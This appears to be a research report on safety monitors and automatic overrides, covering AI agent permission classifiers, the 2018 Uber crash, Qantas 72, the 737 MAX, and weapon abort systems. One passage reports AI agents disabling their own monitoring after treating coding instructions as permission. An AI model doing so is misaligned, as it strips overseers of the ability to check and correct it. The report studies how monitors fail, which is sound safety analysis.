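Blocked tool calls should be the easiest of the three to check, because the exact command is on record and would certainly have run if the classifier had allowed it. An investigator could run it in a copy of the system, as Caper does, and see what it would have destroyed, but would still have to ask the user whether they wanted that result. Doing this for a random sample of blocked and allowed calls would give both error rates for real work, which neither the car nor the aircraft records can provide.

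### When people switch the monitor off

A monitor prevents nothing while it is off. If half of all pilots switched off a system that prevents 98% of collisions, it would prevent only 49%, assuming those pilots were at average risk. A system that prevents 80% would save more people if no pilot found it annoying enough to switch off.

Lane-keeping systems steer a car back when it drifts out of its lane. PARTS found that cars with lane keeping, but not the more advanced lane centring, had only 5% fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. It suggests that one reason may be that drivers turn the systems off, especially in older models, but it cannot confirm this without data on which systems were on. Cars that only warned the driver about drifting had no statistically significant reduction.

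Claude Code's permission prompts had the same problem. Users went on to approve nearly everything the prompts interrupted. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off the permission checks or told the software to stop asking about a shell command. Auto mode interrupts much less often, and may protect users partly by giving them less reason to turn off the checks. A test of how many dangerous commands the classifier catches would not measure this benefit.

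Some people adjust a monitor instead of abandoning it. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, use fixed settings to forbid the most dangerous commands and let the classifier judge the rest. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both kept automatic approval for routine work but didn't let the classifier decide where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

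The person who turns off a monitor may not be the person it protects. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking to avoid erratic driving.

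## Accident investigations in which an override failed, was off or caused harm

The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had two automatic systems that could have braked hard for her. One was off, and Uber had programmed the other to wait one second and then brake hard only if that would prevent the crash altogether. Investigators of this crash and several aircraft accidents have established what each monitor detected and why it responded as it did.

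### Tempe, 2018: an emergency brake that was off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself at about 44 mph in Tempe, Arizona, while a woman pushed a bicycle across the road ahead, away from any crossing. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

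Uber's driving software, the primary system, detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
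|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 mph | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | The classification changes to "bicycle", still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | It changes to "other", partly in the car's path, and the software plans to steer around her |
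| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | It changes back to "bicycle", now fully in the path, and the software registers an emergency |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | The human operator takes the wheel |

Uber had set three rules for emergencies:

1. The software held back braking for one second, while it checked that the hazard was real or the operator took over.
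2. It could brake no harder than 7 m/s², and the braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second.
3. If braking within those limits could not prevent the crash, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to soften the impact.

Uber told investigators that it introduced the delay because false alarms might cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times, though some or all of those collisions may have been unrelated to false alarms.

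The limits on braking mattered at least as much as the delay, and removing the delay alone would probably not have saved the woman. The car was about 22 metres from her when the software registered the emergency, and it could not stop in that distance within Uber's limits, so under the third rule it would have sounded the alert a second earlier but still not braked hard. If Uber had dropped the third rule too, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, because the brakes would have taken more than a second to reach full force. Tempe's police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road, which might just have stopped it in time.

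Uber relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency. She looked down towards where she had put her phone six seconds before impact, and looked up about one second before. Records show her account was streaming a television show throughout the drive. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped the car by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car.

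#### What the Volvo's own brakes would have done

The Volvo also had a factory emergency braking system that could react to pedestrians, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber's worry about false alarms concerned its own software. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the factory system was switched off because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the car had no way to choose between conflicting braking commands.

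Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car did not have to stop to avoid her.

The figure of 17 out of 20 may be too optimistic. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking. A closed-course test by Thatcham Research in the UK is better evidence. Thatcham drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

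In Uber's own simulation, software from six months after the crash also avoided the collision, but by then the developers knew exactly what the software had to recognise.

The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. By December 2018, Uber had made it possible to keep the factory system on by moving its own radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority. Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed its software to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, and false braking is harder to avoid at higher speeds.

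Engineers chose to switch off the Volvo's monitor, but AI agents have also weakened their own monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to do this, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Qantas flight 72, 2008: a monitor that accepted false data

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight computers twice pushed the nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced both dives to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the A330's computers lower the nose when the angle passes a threshold, whatever the pilots are doing with the controls.

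The pilots were the primary system, and they were flying the aircraft correctly. Two minutes before the first dive, one of the three units that supply flight data to the computers began sending occasional spikes, or wildly wrong values. The true angle of attack was 2.3 degrees, but some of the spikes gave it as 50.6 degrees.

#### The flaw in the filter

The computers had a filter to deal with errors of this kind. It worked as follows:

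1. The computers compared the three units' readings 25 times a second. If one reading differed too much from the middle one for more than a second, they rejected the unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. The computers normally used the average of readings 1 and 2. If either strayed too far from the middle reading, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they took the current average of readings 1 and 2. For this one sample, they did not compare it with the third reading or limit how far it could jump.

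A single short spike did no harm because it ended before the third step. On flight 72, however, one spike started the 1.2-second period and ended before the computers could reject the unit, and another was present when the period ran out. The computers averaged 50.6 and 2.3 degrees and acted on an angle of attack of about 26 degrees.

The middle of the three readings would have been about right, since the other two units were working normally. But Airbus had a good reason not to use it, because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage and can both be wrong in the same way when the aircraft slips sideways. The middle reading would then be wrong too. Using the average protected the aircraft from an error shared by two sensors, but gave a single faulty sensor more influence.

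Averaging also made an absurd reading look plausible. The computers turned off the stall protection if the angle they were using was above 30 degrees. The reading of 50.6 degrees would have turned it off, but the average of 26 degrees did not.

#### Two dives and 119 injuries

Two protective functions responded to the false angle, and the computers added their effects. Stall protection moved the elevators (the control surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose) by 4 degrees, and a function that counters pitch-up at high speed moved them by another 6. The aircraft pitched 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 650 feet. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not change its pitch with their controls.

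The dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

The second dive came less than three minutes later. An internal check had already switched control of the elevators from the first flight computer to the next, but that computer used the same filter, which also let through spikes from the same faulty unit. Wyman and Johnson warned about this weakness in identical backup software. The second dive was less severe, partly because further faults had turned off the stall protection and left only the other function.

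The ATSB found that peer reviews, a safety assessment and tests in the early 1990s had all missed the flaw, because Airbus had not fully considered frequent spikes from a single unit. Airbus had considered two sensors going wrong together, but judged it extremely improbable. Airbus redesigned the filter after the accident.

The accident could hardly have happened close to the ground, where a false intervention would do the most harm, because Airbus had in effect given the monitor less power there. Below 500 feet, stall protection acted only if the high angle of attack lasted at least two seconds, and the filter would have rejected a faulty unit before then. The other function worked only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of height after a false pitch-down, even if the pilots did nothing.

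### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: too much authority for one sensor

DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

Both aircraft had a function called MCAS, which automatically lowered the nose when the angle of attack seemed too high. Albright's *case study lion air 610* (2019) explains that the MAX's larger engines made it unstable in some rare flight conditions, and that Boeing used MCAS to avoid certifying a new type of aircraft or retraining pilots. Like the F-16's automatic pull-up, MCAS could override the pilots' choice of pitch, though it was not an emergency system.

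As the Lion Air pilots tried to climb away from the airport, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty angle-of-attack sensor was giving it false readings. According to *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*, a summary of the investigation, MCAS had no other source of data, and Boeing had not disclosed that MCAS existed. The aircraft had similar trouble on its previous flight, after mechanics installed the faulty sensor. That crew's report of the problem was incomplete, and nobody fixed it.

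Engineers call a part like this sensor a single point of failure, because its failure alone makes the whole function fail. The A330 compared each sensor's reading with those of two others and accepted a false one only because of a coincidence of timing, while the 737 MAX made no such comparison.

Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, published its findings in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). As quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, KNKT identified the reliance on one sensor as a weakness and criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Boeing had followed US guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing had also not examined what would happen if MCAS repeatedly activated by mistake. Even if each activation has only a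 small effect, the effects can add up until the pilots can no longer counter them.

Based on these assumptions, Boeing had classified an MCAS malfunction as "major", a category that covers reduced safety margins and injuries but not the loss of the aircraft. Under the US certification guidance that the ATSB describes, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. That rule does not apply to malfunctions rated only as major, so the classification probably made it easier to accept a design with one sensor.

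#### Boeing's redesign

Boeing announced three changes to MCAS in 2019. The system would activate only if the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors agreed, it would activate only once in response to a false reading, and pilots would always be able to overcome its effect by pulling on the control column.

With only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't determine which sensor is right, so it does nothing. The F-16's automatic pull-up has the same default. If both sensors were wrong in the same way, comparing them would not catch the error, and the limits on how often and how strongly the software can act would have to protect the aircraft.

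### Corrections in opposite directions

Uber and Boeing were right to make opposite changes after their accidents, because the monitors had failed in different ways. In the Tempe crash, the car's factory monitor was off when it was needed, and Uber later gave its automatic braking more power. On the A330, the monitor acted on bad data. On the 737 MAX, MCAS acted on bad data and also had too much authority over the pilots, so Boeing reduced that authority after the crashes.

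A remedy for one of these failures may not work for another. Better data from the Volvo's factory sensors would have made no difference in Tempe, because the system that used those sensors was off. On flight 72, a better filter would have prevented both dives without any change to the computers' authority. Either a check against the second sensor or a limit on the system's authority that let the pilots overcome it might have saved the Lion Air 737 MAX.

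Limiting the monitor's authority is the more general of those two repairs because it also works against errors that nobody foresaw. A filter stops only the kinds of false data that its designers thought of, and the A330's filter passed years of review before anyone found the gap. However, a limit on authority weakens the monitor when the monitor is right and the pilots are wrong. For example, the F-16's automatic pull-up would save fewer disoriented pilots if they could overcome it by pushing on the stick.

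How much authority a monitor should have also depends on whether a person can correct its mistakes in time. Uber relied on an operator to notice danger during long drives when the car usually needed no help. Boeing relied on pilots who did not know MCAS existed to respond within three seconds. Both companies could have measured how people behave in these situations. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation.

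### The counts that are missing

Accident reports rarely show how often a monitor fails or how many accidents it has prevented. The ATSB comes closest to giving a failure rate, reporting that flight 72 was the only known case of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. The ATSB considers this rate acceptable because certification rules allow a failure this serious about once in 10 million hours. But a rate estimated from one event is very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one in a billion hours to one in 5 million, and a rate of one in 5 million would break the rule.

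Accident reports cover the harm an override caused but not the crashes it prevented, so they can't settle whether the A330's stall protection or the original MCAS did more good than harm. If the A330's stall protection prevented even one fatal crash in those 28 million hours, it did more good than harm, since nobody died on flight 72. By the same reasoning, the original MCAS would have had to save at least 346 lives to make up for the two crashes.

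Volvo's simulation has a similar gap, because it does not count false stops. Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, and the factory system might have braked needlessly on some of those trips, especially with Uber's radars interfering.

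## Weapons that can abort an attack: proposals, rules and case reports

Much less is public about weapons than about cars and airliners. There are two detailed proposals, a US policy, and official reviews of a few engagements that went wrong. Nobody appears to have published how often an automatic abort on a fielded weapon works, or how often it cancels an attack that should have gone ahead.

### Where an attack can still be stopped

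| Stage | What can stop the attack | Fallback | Harm the fallback can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | An operator, or software that controls the launch | Hold fire | An incoming missile or an attacker gets through |
| In flight | An operator using a data link, or an onboard check | Divert, circle or self-destruct | The weapon or its wreckage comes down on someone else |
| Final seconds | An onboard check | Steer aside, disarm or self-destruct | Debris or an unexploded warhead lands near the target |

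Operators can redirect a modern Tomahawk cruise missile by satellite, and operators of some small attack drones can call off a dive after ordering it. Both need a working data link, which an enemy may jam. Russia's V2U munition can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. If such a weapon has no working link, only an onboard check can abort its attack.

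A few missiles have for years had an onboard check that can abort an attack. Storm Shadow, a European cruise missile, compares the view from its infrared camera with a stored picture of the target. If it cannot find the target and the risk to civilians is high, it can fly to a crash point that planners chose in advance. Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile, can destroy itself if it finds no valid target in its search area.

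We can estimate the commit point for an onboard check in much the same way as for a car. Suppose a missile flies at 250 m/s, can turn at 5 g (about 50 m/s²), and has to come down 300 metres to one side of a hospital. Moving sideways by a distance $s$ at acceleration $a$ takes $\sqrt{2s/a}$, or about 3.5 seconds here. The missile has to begin its turn about 870 metres from the hospital, and has to detect the red cross on the roof from even further away. Disarming the warhead takes less time, but several hundred kilograms of metal and fuel would still hit the building.

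### The ethical governor

In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech demonstrated an "ethical governor" for armed robots. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and withholds permission to fire by default. It handles each proposed attack as follows:

1. It turns sensor and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
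2. It compares these with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the mission's own rules. If the attack would break any of them, the robot holds fire.
3. It checks whether the mission's rules require the attack. If they do not, the robot holds fire.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to others. If every option does too much harm for the target's importance, the robot holds fire.

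The demonstration used a simulated drone that tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

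The taxi scenario shows how much the governor depends on numbers that people supply. The simulation rated the convoy's importance at 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, which allowed a low level of harm to civilians. A rating of 1 would have allowed none, and a 5 would have allowed a high level. The weapon statistics were also invented. The governor applies the numbers it is given consistently, but it cannot correct an officer who rates every target as a 5.

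Arkin's design also assumes that the robot can tell combatants from civilians and estimate how certain it is. The governor gets this information from the robot's own perception system, though it can also draw on outside intelligence. If the perception system mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one, the governor will probably treat it as military too, even if it applies its rules correctly. The governor's code is independent of the primary system's, but much of its information comes from the same source.

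Arkin argues that a robot can risk holding fire when the situation is uncertain, because it does not need to protect itself. This gives it an advantage over a frightened soldier, but the advantage disappears when the weapon is defending other people, as an air defence battery does.

### Minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz call Arkin's governor the most advanced prototype of "maximally-just" autonomy, but think it is too ambitious because software that reasons about proportionality and rules of engagement can get them wrong in many ways. Their alternative, "minimally-just AI" or MinAI, leaves the choice of target to people and adds only a short, hard-coded list of reasons to abort: protected symbols such as the Red Cross, protected places such as hospitals and religious sites, and signs of surrender, including beacons.

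MinAI and the target check in Storm Shadow both cancel attacks, but they do opposite things when they recognise nothing.

| Check | If it recognises nothing | How it can fail to prevent a wrongful attack | How it can cancel a lawful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target matching, as in Storm Shadow | Abort | The stored picture shows the wrong building | Smoke or damage hides the real target |
| Ethical governor | Hold fire | The robot's perception mistakes civilians for soldiers | The robot is not certain enough about a real enemy |
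| MinAI | Attack | The seeker misses a symbol, or there is none | The seeker sees a symbol that is fake or absent |

If MinAI misses a symbol, the weapon does what it would have done without the check. Adding MinAI should therefore not cause more wrongful attacks, as long as people choose targets as carefully as before and no aborted weapon lands on someone. MinAI protects only the people and places on its list. Most schools and homes carry no symbol, so a weapon would need their locations in advance to avoid them.

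#### Fake and hidden symbols

An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this would be perfidy, which the laws of war forbid, and that checking the site with the Red Cross would expose the fake. The weapon aborts only for symbols its planners did not expect, so they could order a second strike that ignores the fake. This limits how often the trick works, but it also means that MinAI will not stop a strike on a real hospital if planners have wrongly decided that its symbol is fake.

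An enemy could also alter a real symbol so that a camera misses it. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers put markings resembling wear on stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A second team found that networks which first locate a sign in the whole scene still recognised the altered signs. Galliott and Scholz take this as evidence that the danger had been exaggerated, though they call for more research. In 2018, however, several researchers from the first experiment used a printed poster to hide a stop sign from one of these networks in about 85% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors.

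Their answer to attacks on the seeker itself is weaker. They argue that a humanitarian site would not shoot at an incoming missile, so if someone damages the seeker in self-defence, the weapon no longer needs the check. But an air defence crew may be a few hundred metres from a hospital and know nothing about the missile's target.

The proposal also includes sharing the code and training images openly, so that researchers can find weaknesses and poorer countries can afford the technology. Attackers could practise on the same code. Sharing may still be worthwhile, since secrecy would not protect the design for long once an enemy had recovered an unexploded missile.

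#### Does a weapon have to recognise civilians?

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons violate the legal principle of distinction because they cannot reliably tell legitimate targets from protected people. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that this misunderstands the principle, which forbids combatants to make civilians the object of attack or to attack indiscriminately. Armies can lawfully use artillery shells, for example, even though a shell cannot recognise anyone.

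If the duty falls on the people who use the weapon, an imperfect abort function can still be worth adding, but it does not excuse a commander who had no good reason to think the target was military.

#### False confidence

Planners who know that a missile will abort if it detects a red cross may check their targets less carefully. If MinAI stopped 80% of wrongly ordered attacks, but planners ordered five times as many of them, the same number would go through as without MinAI.

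Galliott and Scholz say that normal military targeting procedures would keep the risks of MinAI under control. They warn that people who rely on more advanced systems may lose their own skill at moral decisions, but they do not explain why MinAI would avoid this problem. MinAI intervenes less often than a governor would, which should make people depend on it less, but when a check rarely intervenes, planners can also come to overestimate what it would catch.

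### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries had several safeguards against this, including crews who could stop a launch and equipment that could signal an aircraft for identification.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. A UK Ministry of Defence board of inquiry reported in 2004 that Patriot had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew thought it was coming for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board believed that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

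| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Patriot's classification of the object | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq |
| Encrypted identification signal | The Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed |
| A second, unencrypted signal | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| The crew's judgement | The crew relied on Patriot's classification and had trained to react quickly, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
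| Information from headquarters | The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the US |

Some of these safeguards shared a cause of failure. The crew were supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but they relied mainly on the software's own classification, so they made the same error. Because the communications equipment was missing, the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace, and it was harder for anyone who had that picture to stop them. The two identification signals seem to have failed for separate reasons, one in the aircraft and one on the ground.

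An aircraft's failure to answer an identification signal is also weak evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't answer either. Missiles never answer, so the Tornado's silence appeared to confirm the software's mistake.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, and nobody was hurt.

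The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. It found that the identification system had also performed poorly in training exercises, that the batteries were badly connected to the wider air picture, and that Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. More control helps if operators also have better information. The battery's crew already made the final decision to fire on the Tornado, and an additional control would probably not have changed that decision.

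#### The cost of holding fire

The board put the number of coalition flights at about 41,000. With some 60 batteries in the field, Patriot had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could produce a shootdown. A monitor that checked only launches would have faced a much higher base rate of friendly aircraft, because they made up two of the 11 targets Patriot engaged. The other nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles.

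Suppose a monitor had checked all 11 engagements and cancelled half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. On average, it would have saved one aircraft and let through 0.9 ballistic missiles. Whether that is an improvement depends on where the missiles would have landed, since a missile can fall harmlessly in empty desert or hit a camp and kill far more people than an aircraft carries. As with the earlier cost-based threshold, the monitor should require stronger evidence to cancel a shot when more people are under the incoming missile.

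Holding fire can also be temporary. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado might have gained several seconds to gather evidence by waiting, but to know how long they could wait, they would have needed a monitor that calculated the latest useful moment to fire.

### Minab, 2026: when the target data is out of date

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

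AI's role in the strike is disputed. The US military was using Palantir's Maven targeting system, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

If press accounts of the intelligence are right, a monitor that checked the strike against the same outdated records would have approved it, whether a person or an AI had chosen the target. The building might also have matched an old image, because a change of use doesn't necessarily change the shape of the roof. MinAI would have needed a visible sign that the building was a school, or a list of schools from a source other than the target file. A recent image of children in the yard could also have revealed the error if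 a person or system had examined it before the commit point.

### What the rules require

The laws of war already include a duty to abort. Under Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those carrying out an attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The article does not require a weapon to have a sensor that could make this apparent. (The United States has not ratified the protocol.)

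The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Under the directive, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions and any other relevant constraints. If a weapon cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Developers should also minimise failures, but this does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

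This rule is well suited to stopping a drone that circles for too long or drifts out of its zone. It is much less useful when the order itself is mistaken, because a weapon sent to the wrong building would still arrive within its set time and area. Developers must also account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, but the directive does not require a weapon to recognise a hospital or a red cross.

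The U.S. Department of Defense generally requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit that exemption, although its failures are among the best documented. Exempt systems must still pass realistic tests.

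The directive does not require a human operator in the loop. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. However, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a NOTUS article, cites an official as saying that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive.

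#### The pending revision

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the existing review as current on 23 September, and no new version of the directive appears to be public.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the revised rules would prevent friendly fire. Gallego warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or civilians so that the host country would close its bases to US forces. An abort function could help prevent such an attack, but an adversary could also trick the abort function.

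The memorandum also affects who may control a monitor. The White House wants to ensure that no company can stop US forces from using an AI system they depend on. A supplier could probably still build an abort function that the military controls, but not one that lets the supplier block a strike. This issue was already in dispute. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

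The Senate committee's draft defence bill, which Liang describes, would write the review process into law. It would also require a way for operators to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. The House version is less specific, and Liang reported in the summer that it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

#### The Red Cross and the UN talks

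Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and enough human supervision to allow timely intervention and deactivation. An abort function would therefore not make an autonomous weapon that targets people acceptable to the ICRC. Galliott and Scholz's missile differs because people choose its target and the software can only cancel the attack.

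States have not agreed on a standard for human control of autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 of them backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN expert talks on these weapons, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Australia did not join them. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight".

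None of these phrases specifies how much time or information a person needs. The crew that shot down the Tornado controlled the launch, but they had about a minute to decide and their screen was wrong. Negotiators who want human control to work as a safeguard would have to decide whether a decision made under those conditions counts as human control.

### The missing measurements

Galliott and Scholz report no tests of MinAI, and Arkin's scenarios show how the governor works but not how often it fails. Manufacturers of missiles with onboard aborts may have better figures, but no error rates appear to be public. The Patriot reviews come closest to a measurement, but they cover a system that fired when it should not have, so we cannot learn from them how well an added monitor would have worked.

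The 49% reduction in crashes that researchers found for emergency braking cannot substitute for the missing data on weapons. A weapon's monitor has to overrule someone who meant to attack, whereas drivers almost never want to hit the car in front. An enemy may also be trying to deceive the monitor, a problem that braking systems don't face from other drivers, and the monitor's fallback may leave defenders exposed. Records of strikes are also worse than records of crashes, which police document in peacetime. The site of a strike may be in enemy territory, where investigators cannot establish who was there.

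Liang says the incident repository in the Senate draft would track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records would help analysts calculate error rates, but they would also need to know how many attacks the monitors checked and which of the aborted attacks were lawful.

Developers could measure how often the seeker misses symbols by flying it towards marked buildings on an aircraft, without firing a weapon. They would need about 300 realistic approaches without a miss to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one symbol in 100. The approaches would have to include smoke, bad angles and deliberate camouflage. Similar flights over unmarked buildings would measure false aborts.

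Keeping the test results current would be harder. Wood and Hamilton point out that military AI models benefit from retraining on recent battlefield data, that small changes in training can change their behaviour unexpectedly, and that testing one version can take longer than developing the next. They suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside weapons companies so that review runs alongside development. The advisers could catch a bad design early, but a retrained seeker would still have to repeat the test flights.
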